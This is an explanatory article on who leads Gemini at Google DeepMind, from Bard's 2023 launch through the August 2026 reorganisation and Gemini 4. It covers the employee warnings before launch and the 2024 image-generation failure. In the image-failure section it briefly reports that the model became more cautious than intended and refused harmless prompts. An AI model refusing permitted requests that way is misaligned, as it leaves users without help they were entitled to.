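# Who Leads Gemini at Google DeepMind, from Bard to Gemini 4

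## From Bard to the Gemini app: the product and its two heads

Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the consumer assistant that runs on them, which began in 2023 as the chatbot Bard. As of December 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind, which trains the models, and oversees the app as part of that job. Josh Woodward heads the app. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer, the three researchers who shared technical direction of the models, had all left or announced their departure by August 2026.

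| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of the lab | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | April 2023 to August 2026 |
| Chief of the lab | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | since August 2026 |
| Technical co-leads of the models | Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Noam Shazeer | Dean from April 2023; all three gone or going by August 2026 |
| Chief AI Architect of Google | Koray Kavukcuoglu | since June 2025 |
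| Product head (Bard, then the Gemini app) | Sissie Hsiao | December 2022 to April 2025 |
| Product head (Gemini app) | Josh Woodward | since April 2025 |

### Models, app and lab

News coverage often gives the title "head of Gemini" to people with different jobs. The model leads decide how Google designs and trains the models. The head of the app decides which features the assistant offers and when they launch. The chief of the lab manages the research staff and answers for their work to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

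The app is older than the Gemini models it is named after. Bard opened to the public in March 2023 and got its first Gemini model only in December of that year, when *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) announced that a mid-sized version called Gemini Pro would now power it. The models also serve many other products. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of memos to staff from August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis mentioned demand from developers and businesses, and the AI features in Google Search. Google still announces new models and adds them to the app separately. It announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, and *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026) reported that paying subscribers began to get it in the app on 13 October.

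The distinction matters most when something goes wrong, because a fault in the app may come from a choice its own team made, as it did in February 2024, rather than from the underlying model.

### Bard as a labelled experiment

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no public chatbot. It already had the technology, and had shown LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in 2021. But it kept its chatbot experiments mostly private because such models were unpredictable, according to Albergotti's (2025) Semafor article, *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*. In December 2022, Google gave Sissie Hsiao a hundred days to build a chatbot for release, according to 9to5Google (2025). Hsiao had worked at Google since 2006, on Search, Docs, Analytics and advertising, and had run its voice assistant, Google Assistant, since 2021.

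Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it first to a group of chosen testers. Bard ran on a reduced version of LaMDA. Pichai explained in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that a much smaller model needs less computing power, so Google could serve more users and gather more feedback.

On 21 March Google opened a sign-up page to people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hsiao wrote the launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), with Eli Collins, then a vice president for research. They called Bard an early experiment. A pop-up window in the product also called it an experiment and warned that its answers would sometimes be wrong. Bard often offered several drafts of a reply, and a "Google it" button opened a search so that users could check its answers. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep it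 helpful and on topic. The post included one of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a common houseplant. In a launch-day memo reported by Fortune (2023), Pichai also warned employees, about 80,000 of whom had tried Bard, that "things will go wrong."

There is a good case for releasing a chatbot this way. A language model composes its answer by picking likely next words, so its faults depend heavily on the question, and no company can list in advance the questions that millions of strangers will ask. Eighty thousand employees make a large test group, but they all work for the same company and probably know more than most people about how software fails. If some errors will appear only in public use, it is sensible to start with a small group of users, tell them what they are dealing with, and correct the product as reports come in. Limiting Bard's sign-up to two countries reduced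 the number of people exposed, and the drafts and the search button discouraged them from trusting a single answer. Delay would also have had a downside, since anyone who wanted a chatbot could already use ChatGPT, which made errors too. Some Google employees believed that Bard had gone through sufficient safety checks and was safer than its competitors.

Other employees thought the company was not listening to the feedback it already had. Bloomberg reported their account in April 2023, drawing on 18 current and former workers and internal documents (reprinted in full in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers on scuba diving could well end in serious injury or death. In February 2023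 an employee asked Google in an internal group message not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. In March, members of the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Their manager, the AI governance lead Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter.

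The same workers said the standard for release had changed. Google scores a product's readiness in several categories. After management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, Gennai told the review team that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be good enough for launch at 80 or 85%. The team would otherwise have wanted 99%. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive new products' failings if the company called the products experiments.

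Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. Gennai said the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that a limited experimental launch was appropriate with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

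Gennai disputes who set aside the reviewers' view that Bard was unready, but does not deny that they held it. Most of Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and they describe warnings before the launch rather than injuries after it, so the report cannot settle whether Bard did much harm. It does weaken the argument for learning from users, because that argument assumes the company acts on what testers tell it, and Google launched Bard after thousands of testers had seen a plea to wait. Calling Bard an "experiment" told users to check its answers and, if the employees are right, also lowered the standard the product had to meet. A disclaimer is adequate protection against minor errors, such as a misnamed houseplant, but much less useful to someone who acts on dangerous ones, such as bad advice about diving.

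### The merger, the new name and the move into the lab

A month after launching Bard, Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain (part of the Google Research division) and DeepMind (which Hassabis co-founded in 2010). Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI.

Pichai and Hassabis set out the new lines of authority on 20 April 2023 in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged lab. Dean became Google's Chief Scientist and reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis, though he would work alongside Hassabis and head the most important technical projects. The first of these, a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, became Gemini. James Manyika, another senior executive, took charge of what remained of Google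 Research. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023) named the next layer of leaders. Zoubin Ghahramani joined a research leadership team under Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new board overseeing the lab's scientific direction. Collins became the lab's vice president of product.

Bard and Hsiao stayed outside the lab, although the other person who had signed the chatbot's launch post now worked for Hassabis. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* places the chatbot, until October 2024, in Knowledge & Information, the division that also ran Search and advertising. Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan headed the division. The people building Google's most advanced models therefore worked for a different executive from the people running its public chatbot.

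Google renamed Bard to Gemini on 8 February 2024. Hsiao (2024) explained in *Bard becomes Gemini* that the app had always been meant to give people direct access to Google's models, and that its name should reflect the most capable family of them. Hsiao's title also changed, to general manager of "Gemini experiences" and Google Assistant, but the announcement did not change any reporting lines.

By this time most of the 2023 limits were gone. The app worked in more than 40 languages and over 230 countries and territories, it was coming to phones, and for $19.99 a month subscribers could use Ultra 1.0, then the largest Gemini model. Hsiao no longer called the product an experiment. On safety, the post instead cited work done before release: extensive checks of the paid version, including red-teaming by outsiders (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), and further training on human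 feedback.

Two weeks later Google had to switch off part of the app. At the start of February it had added a feature that made pictures, including of people, and users found that requests for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope produced women and people of colour. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, traced the failure to two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone in any country who asked for a football player would not see only one ethnicity, but it had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

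Raghavan apologised, suspended images of people and promised extensive testing before their return. He would not promise that the app would never again produce something offensive or inaccurate, and recommended Google Search for current events and other contested subjects. Pichai was harsher in a note to staff obtained by NPR (Michigan Public, 2024), calling the responses "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming.

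Raghavan also distinguished the app from Google's underlying models. The pictures came from a different model, Imagen 2, and the tuning was part of the feature that the product side had built around it. So the failure was the app's, and Raghavan, as the executive above Hsiao, answered for it rather than the head of the lab.

The episode both supports and undercuts Hsiao's approach. Users found the fault and Google withdrew the feature about three weeks after its launch, which is how learning from the public should work. But a few prompts for historical figures would have shown the fault before launch, and Pichai's list of remedies amounts to an admission that the checks had been too weak. Google had also released the feature under conditions quite unlike Bard's first weeks, in a product it was selling by subscription around the world.

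On 17 October 2024, Pichai (2024) told employees in *The AI opportunity* that Hsiao's app team was joining Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Raghavan left the division to become Google's Chief Technologist, and the Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home went to the hardware division. Pichai expected the move to improve feedback between the teams and get new models into the app faster. He also thought it would improve the efficiency of post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a raw model into a usable assistant. His reasons all concerned speed, efficiency or momentum. He did not include safety, although in February he had offered structural changes as part of the answer to a safety failure. Bringing the app's staff closer to the people who understood the models might well have improved safety too.

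### Woodward's app

Hsiao ran the app inside the lab for less than six months. On 2 April 2025, Google told staff that she was stepping down immediately and that Josh Woodward would replace her. Woodward led Google Labs, which turns the company's AI models into trial products. He kept that job, and Hsiao planned to return to Google in a new role after a short break, according to a company spokesperson cited in Reuters' *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025).

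Hassabis wrote to staff that the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". Hsiao described her time as the first chapter of the Bard story and Woodward's as the second. Albergotti, who broke the news, attributed the change to a shift in competition from the models to the products built around them. The week before, Google had released Gemini 2.5, which took first place in a public ranking where users vote on chatbots' answers, but a new image generator from OpenAI drew more attention. Woodward's group had produced NotebookLM, a popular tool that turns a user's documents into something like a podcast, and Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. On this reading, Google had strong models and wanted someone who could get people to use them. Albergotti thought Hsiao had been a good choice for the earlier period, when a large and deliberate company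 had to learn to move like a startup. In the passages he quoted from the memos, no one blamed her for Bard's errors or for the images.

The number of users has grown quickly since. The app had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), and Google put the figure above 950 million in August 2026, a rise of more than a quarter. It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to Woodward. Google also released Gemini 3, a much stronger model, in November 2025. On a podcast in April 2026, Hassabis credited the lab's faster pace to the 2023 merger, which combined Brain's computing resources with DeepMind's research culture, and to a return to startup habits: "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly". A monthly count also doesn't distinguish people who opened the app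 once from those who rely on it every day.

Woodward still asks users what is wrong, as Hsiao did, but more publicly. On 8 July 2026 he asked on X what Gemini still could not do well and what Google should have fixed long ago. By the next morning he had more than 1,700 answers. He said he had read them all, and he published ten with a response to each, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). The first problem was unreliable connections to Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software, where Woodward conceded that the app needed more work. The second was inconsistent use of tools, which he expected future models to improve. The third was poor ways of organising chats, where he thought Google's existing solution needed a complete rethink. Some requests surprised him, such as the wish to change models mid-conversation.

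This is good evidence that the head of the app listens to its regular users, but it shows little about safety. Woodward had asked what the app did badly, and the complaints in the newspaper's account were all about reliability and missing features. People misled by a chatbot may not know it, and those harmed by one are unlikely to say so in reply to a post on X.

Woodward stayed in his role when the lab's leadership changed in August 2026. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu, who reports to him, in charge of the app, model development and research. Hassabis told staff that he had total confidence in "Koray, Josh, and the rest of the GDM [Google DeepMind] exec team". Woodward was still speaking for the app on 17 November, when he announced that a feature called Tasks would be free in six countries.

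Tasks is an agent that carries out the steps of an errand itself. It appeared in May as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers only. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that with the November update it can phone businesses, book appointments and make purchases for users, who can send it errands by text message or email without opening the app. Rijo (2026) adds in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that the calls work in all but five US states and that purchases use tokens from Visa and Mastercard, which are substitute numbers that let users buy without giving the shop their real card number.

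Google is starting with a few countries, as it did with Bard, but the consequences of an error are different. In 2023 a wrong answer had no effect until somebody believed it and acted on it, and most of Bard's safeguards (the pop-up, the drafts, the search button) gave that person a reason to stop and check. Users have less chance to check when an agent has already placed the call or paid for the goods.

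## The researchers who directed the models: Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu

*Gemini* (2023), the first Gemini technical report, credits Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals as the two "Overall Gemini Technical Leads", responsible for the technical direction of the whole effort. It lists Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu separately as programme leads, responsible for the effort's organisation. Noam Shazeer, who later became the third technical co-lead, was not working at Google at the time.

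### The job in the credit lists

Technical direction means choices such as how to design the network, how large to make it, what to train it on and how to divide the available computers among experiments. The project was too large for two people to make all of these choices, and the credits name 34 others who led or co-led sub-teams for text, vision, audio, data, evaluation, safety, computing infrastructure and other areas. Slav Petrov directed post-training. Sissie Hsiao and Amar Subramanya ran the chatbot's programme, and four more people directed its technical side. Dean and Vinyals were therefore responsible for how the models worked as a whole. Their role did not formally put them in charge of staff, launches or the app's features, though they were senior enough to have some influence over all of these.

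Those credits come from a revision Google made after Bard became Gemini. In the launch version of *Gemini*, from December 2023, Petrov was one of two co-leads for fine-tuning and Yonghui Wu was one of three for text. In the revision, Petrov is the overall lead for post-training and Wu is one of the app's four technical leads. They may have gained authority between the two versions, or Google may have given more accurate titles to the work they were already doing.

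By July 2025 Google had dropped the titles. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists more than 3,000 people in random order under the single heading "Contributors". Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu are on the list, as are Hassabis, Hsiao, Josh Woodward and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, but nothing distinguishes them from the other contributors.

A list with titles shows how a team described its members' responsibilities on a certain date, but not who won an argument or who could overrule whom. A list without titles shows only who took part. Shazeer's case illustrates the difference between authority and influence. The first report doesn't list him among the leads, yet the models it describes use two of his inventions. The 2025 list includes him among thousands of names, although he was by then a co-lead.

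### The work they brought to Gemini

Dean's main contribution before Gemini was to the systems that train large models. Training on a single chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Dean was the first author of *Large scale distributed deep networks* (2012), on training one network across many machines. He later co-wrote the paper on Pathways, a Google system in which a single program coordinates all the chips in a training run.

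Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips, spread over more than one data centre. With so many chips, hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the run lost tens of seconds, then continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed while the failed ones recovered. Previously, the whole run would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this was relatively simple to build because Pathways has one controller with a view of the entire system.

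Vinyals worked on how neural networks process language. In 2014, Vinyals published *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks* with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le, who was later one of the app's technical leads. In their design, one network condenses a sentence into a list of numbers. Another uses those numbers to write a new sentence one word at a time, taking into account the words it has already written. This worked well for translation, but the list had a fixed length, so a long passage had to fit into the same space as a short one.

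The Transformer, which Shazeer and seven co-authors introduced in 2017, removed that bottleneck. Its attention mechanism lets the model draw directly on every earlier token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it mixes into the result. Every layer of the network repeats this process in many parallel "heads", each of which can attend to something different.

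A running model stores the attention keys and values for the whole conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. This takes a lot of memory, because in the original design each attention head has its own set. In 2019 Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, which uses less memory because the heads in each layer keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values.

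Take an invented model with 32 layers, 32 heads in each layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number. With separate keys and values, each token needs:

2 (one key and one value) × 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes

A conversation of 32,000 tokens, about the most that Gemini 1.0 could handle, would then take up 16.8 gigabytes. If the heads share their keys and values, the calculation counts 1 head instead of 32, and the same conversation needs about 0.5 gigabytes. Sharing lets the same chips hold many more conversations at once, although the network stays nearly as large. It can also reduce quality somewhat, because the heads differ less from one another. *Gemini* gives multi-query attention as an example of the efficient methods the 1.0 models use.

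Shazeer and Dean also co-wrote a 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts models, the design Gemini 2.5 uses. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Google can therefore make the model larger without a proportional increase in computation per token.

Dean and Vinyals developed distillation, a method for making models smaller, with Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary training shows a model only which word came next. In distillation, a large "teacher" model supplies probabilities for the possible next words, so the small "student" also learns which alternatives were nearly right. Vinyals described the original experiment in a May 2026 conversation among the four leads, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Hinton had tried the idea on a tiny set of images, and Vinyals wanted to show that it worked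 at scale. They trained 50 models on 300 million images, including specialists in subjects such as cars or wild animals, and distilled them into one model that was much more accurate than a single model trained on the images directly.

Google now needs only one good teacher model for distillation, which it uses for Gemini 2.5 models of the "Flash" size and below. It keeps only part of the teacher's probabilities to save storage. New Flash models have kept matching or beating the previous generation's larger Pro models, though Vinyals had not expected the gains to last.

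Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, after earning a doctorate in computer science and working under the AI researcher Yann LeCun at New York University. In an August 2026 memo, Sundar Pichai credited him with starting the lab's deep learning team and leading work on DQN and WaveNet.

DQN, or deep Q-network, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible move, the network estimates how many points will follow. After making a move, it adds the points it won to its estimate for the best next move, compares the total with its earlier estimate, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Vinyals later led AlphaStar, which applied reinforcement learning to StarCraft II, a strategy game with thousands of moves and much of the map hidden. AlphaStar first imitated human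 games, then improved by playing against versions of itself, and reached grandmaster level in 2019.

The methods have changed a lot since then, but reinforcement learning is now a large part of how Google trains Gemini. For Gemini 2.5, Google used more computing power for reinforcement learning and included tasks that take several steps or need tools such as a search engine. It also used this training to teach the models to work through a problem at length before answering.

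WaveNet is closer to how Gemini generates text. It produced speech as raw audio, with thousands of samples per second, and predicted each sample from the ones before it, as a language model does with tokens.

### Shazeer's return and Kavukcuoglu's second job

The four had known one another for years. Dean called Shazeer in 2000 to urge him to accept a job at Google, and they shared an office for about three and a half years. Dean also helped recruit Vinyals to Google Brain. When Google was considering buying DeepMind, Dean flew to London, sat through a day of presentations and then asked to see the code. Kavukcuoglu, who had reviewed nearly all of it, explained it file by file.

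Shazeer co-wrote the paper on LaMDA, Bard's first model, but left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, another LaMDA author. Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. exchange4media's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI* (2026) dates Shazeer's return to August 2024. The return was part of a deal with Character.AI that also brought several other researchers to Google DeepMind, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) puts the deal's value at $2.7 billion. Google then made Shazeer a co-lead of Gemini alongside Dean and Vinyals.

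On 11 June 2025 Pichai told company leaders that Kavukcuoglu would become Google's Chief AI Architect, a new post at the rank of senior vice president. In the memo, quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the job of speeding up the use of Google's models in its products, with "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency". Pichai wanted the products to evolve as quickly as the models. Kavukcuoglu had already been telling product teams what future models would probably be able to do so they could plan, and the appointment made this work official.

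In his new post as architect, Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai, but he also remained the lab's chief technology officer and reported to Hassabis in that job, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). The arrangement made sense because someone who helps plan the models can tell product teams what is coming and tell researchers what the products lack. It could also have placed conflicting demands on Kavukcuoglu, for example if a product team wanted help that the lab needed for its next model. Pichai could have settled such a conflict because Hassabis also reported to him.

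Kavukcuoglu also moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Dean later said the eight-hour time difference between the two places was one of the difficulties of merging Google's AI groups.

### The case for one model

The May 2026 conversation took place on the day Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash. The host, Logan Kilpatrick, works for Google DeepMind, so the leads were unlikely to air serious quarrels. The edited transcript is also unreliable about who was speaking, because it attributes the same two jokes to different people in the opening clip and the main text. The conversation is therefore better evidence for the argument the four shared than for their individual opinions.

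That argument began with a half-page memo by Dean. Before the 2023 merger, Vinyals was leading work on general-purpose models at DeepMind, while Dean helped to steer Pathways and the PaLM language models at Google. Dean thought it was "silly" to divide researchers, ideas and computing power in this way. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", reflects the joining of the two efforts. Vinyals expected a single strong model to overtake many of the separate machine-learning systems already in Google's products. Shazeer argued that one very large model can do a great many things, but that building it takes more people and chips than any one of five small teams would have.

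Kavukcuoglu also hoped that what a model learns from one kind of data would help it with others. Google used to make images with one system, Imagen, and video with another, Veo. For Gemini Omni, announced in the same month, it trained a single model on text, images, sound and video. He said that better understanding of text should also help the model simulate the physical world.

A single project also has drawbacks. Kilpatrick remarked that a new ability rarely fits neatly into an existing model, and that the team often has to make up for losses elsewhere. A single project also leaves less room for a rival design. One of the leads (Kavukcuoglu, according to The Transcript Desk) had expected more progress by now on models that keep learning after training, and on looser, more "organic" structures. Kavukcuoglu described this as an old ambition of Dean's and said that the current design had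 so far done better in experiments. Researchers test ideas on a small scale and combine the ones that work, and Shazeer thought the results were a good way to reach agreement. This is a sensible way to use limited computing power, though it probably favours improvements to the existing design over ideas that only work at full size.

The leads differed mostly in where they put their effort. Dean was thinking about future chips for running the models, Shazeer about the models themselves, and Vinyals increasingly about agents. Kavukcuoglu looked after the overall direction and the fit with Google's products. They all wanted one underlying model but disagreed about how many separate Google products people would still see around it. When Kilpatrick asked whether Google would have three products or 10,000 in five years, Shazeer answered that it would have one, "the model". Kavukcuoglu expected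 Search to survive and many more products to appear, because people want information in different forms and a capable model makes products easier to build. Dean also foresaw many products, built on a small number of core technologies.

They also discussed how inefficiently models learn. Shazeer estimated that a model needs about a thousand times as much data as a capable person to reach roughly similar ability. A person may hear a billion words in a lifetime, while Google trains its models on trillions. Kavukcuoglu objected that evolution has, in a sense, already trained people. Shazeer replied that the "source code" people inherit is quite small. If Shazeer was right, better algorithms could help models learn far more from the data Google already has.

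Kavukcuoglu and Dean were asked what they might be announcing a year later. Kavukcuoglu predicted that Google would be starting to rely on its models to improve parts of Gemini. Dean expected agents, guided by researchers, to produce significant components of the models.

On 17 June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI, calling it "a difficult decision", ITWeb reported. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with. Google told Reuters that it was grateful for Shazeer's contributions.

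IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) calls Shazeer's departure a clear blow to Alphabet and says many people credited him with helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. His share of that progress is impossible to measure because thousands of people worked on the models and Google had already used his published ideas. Google could keep using those ideas after he left, but it lost his judgement about what to try next. In May, Kavukcuoglu had called having "this specific group working together" one of the most important factors in Gemini's success.

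## The change of August 2026 and what it meant

On 5 August 2026, seven weeks after Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI, Google changed the head of Google DeepMind and lost its two other technical co-leads. Pichai and Hassabis explained the new structure to staff in two memos. Hassabis handed over the daily running of the lab and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He stayed in charge of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, responsible for the Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the app and developer teams. He remained Google's Chief AI Architect and now reported only to Pichai.

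Pichai also told staff that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, the engineer who had built much of Google's infrastructure with him. Pichai did not mention that Vinyals and Quoc Le were going with them. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out that the new company's website listed all four as founders the same day.

The company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its founders think that science moves slowly because people have to propose an experiment, run it, read the results and start again. They want AI to do all of this, with thousands of experiments running at once. They plan to begin with machine-learning research and use the results to improve their own system, before moving on to goals such as better medicines and clean water. The whole plan depends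 on AI coming up with new ideas to try, which Vinyals conceded current models are not especially good at.

Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop's first funding round, which Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led. Google will supply the company's computing power for the first year and wants to collaborate with it on machine-learning systems research. Google may therefore profit from what its former researchers discover, but it can no longer assign them to Gemini.

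### Google's case for one operating chief

Pichai's main reason for the change was speed. He told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and was concentrating on the areas where it needed to improve.

Kavukcuoglu now directs both the models and the app, and oversees how the rest of Google uses the models, so disputes between a product team and the lab no longer have to pass through two bosses. When programmers complain that Gemini handles a large codebase badly, he can assign people and chips to the problem himself.

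There was already tension between DeepMind and Google Cloud over the limited supply of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to Cai (2026) in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Google Cloud rents computing power to businesses, so it competes with the lab for the same chips. Its senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to help. He had already worked with them more directly than Hassabis had, according to a source in Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026).

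The appointment also formalized a change that had largely happened already. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken over supervision of model development more than a year earlier. Two said Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. Hassabis told staff that "Koray and the leads" had already been looking after the models for some time. A chief executive who no longer manages a lab's main project gives it little direction, but his approval is still an extra step.

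Hassabis said he wanted time for the larger questions because he believed AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks) was close. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would study AGI's effects on society and have few direct reports. A friend told the Financial Times that Hassabis was relieved and excited, since he would keep much of his influence, have more time for Isomorphic and not have to move to the United States. *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, includes the friend's remark.

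Insiders' explanations of why Gemini had fallen behind also support Google's case. *谷歌AI急了！* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that they blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's several leads, which together had left coding short of resources. They also complained of slow internal procedures. Giving one chief the final say directly addresses the disagreements, but not the shortage of computing power.

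### What the critics thought Google had lost

Google was already behind Anthropic and OpenAI when it made the change. Gemini 3 had briefly put it ahead of its competitors in November 2025, but the two companies soon overtook it. Google had planned to release its next flagship model in June 2026. By August it had postponed the release by two months because internal tests showed the model trailing rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai. 财联社 identifies the model as Gemini 3.5 Pro.

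Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news, Reuters reported. The commentator Tae Kim wrote "Game over", and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected people to study Google for years as the incumbent that had every advantage and could not get moving. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, was more generous, calling the four founders' work generational and saying that corporate labs have always struggled to combine research with products.

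The departures could hurt Google most by leaving it with fewer good ideas, which a company that is behind needs as much as quick decisions. A bad choice of what to include in a full training run can waste months of work and many chips. Google had already lost Shazeer's judgement about such choices, and now it lost Dean's and Vinyals's too. Others might follow them. A former DeepMind executive told the Financial Times that several employees had already contacted outside companies about leaving.

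The critics also complained that DeepMind was losing its independence, which Google has reduced in stages since buying the lab in 2014. On 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu assured a meeting of the whole lab that its daily work would stay the same. Two of Cai's sources said the two men also revealed that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Most staff had learned of the leadership change only as it became public. Kavukcuoglu's title also suggested a loss of independence, since he ran the lab as a senior vice president, whereas Hassabis had been its chief executive.

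Insiders told Reuters that Hassabis had used his position to work against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue or a stronger place in the AI race. The Financial Times reported that some executives thought he was not committed enough to commercial work. One example was AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. It helped Hassabis win a Nobel Prize, but Google released it for free and earned little from it relative to the investment. His allies denied that he had neglected the business, and people close to Google said there was no serious conflict.

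If the executives' complaint was fair, it also explains why researchers valued Hassabis. According to 财联社, DeepMind's staff had been fairly free to pursue work with no direct connection to Gemini, and some now feared that commercial demands would displace that work. A lab chief who also has to get models into Google's products has less reason to protect a project that may take ten years and earn no money.

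The change also moved power from London to California. DeepMind developed in London, and Hassabis still works there, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab from Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Hassabis had demanded and won more control after the image failure of 2024, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, but he had given up most of it less than three years later.

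The evidence that the lab lost independence is fairly strong, because several people described what its own leaders told staff. The evidence about how this will affect research is weaker. Moving nontechnical teams doesn't necessarily change which experiments scientists run, and in the memos Pichai kept frontier research among Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities.

### Gemini 4 and the August forecasts

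The research firm SemiAnalysis made the harshest forecast. In August it declared Gemini finished, said DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and put its chances of reaching the state of the art again at zero. 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), which reports a late-November interview with Kavukcuoglu, says Gemini researchers stuck the forecast to their desks as motivation.

In September Kavukcuoglu told a conference that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, as The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported. Google then released four versions in just over five weeks.

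| Model | Dates in 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | Announced at the end of September, general release on 13 October | Complex work in fields such as coding, finance and law |
| Carbon | Announced on 28 October for cyber defenders, general release on 10 November | Cybersecurity and long tasks |
| Hydrogen | Released on 12 November | Fast, cheap everyday coding |
| Neon | Introduced on 18 November | Demanding, frequent work at a lower cost than Carbon |

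*Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) covered the first announcement, and Kavukcuoglu wrote the general release post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). He also introduced the next model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google initially restricted Carbon to people defending computer systems. Google opened it to everyone else with *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) described Hydrogen as the workhorse of the family, less powerful than Argon or Carbon. Kavukcuoglu announced the last of the four models in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

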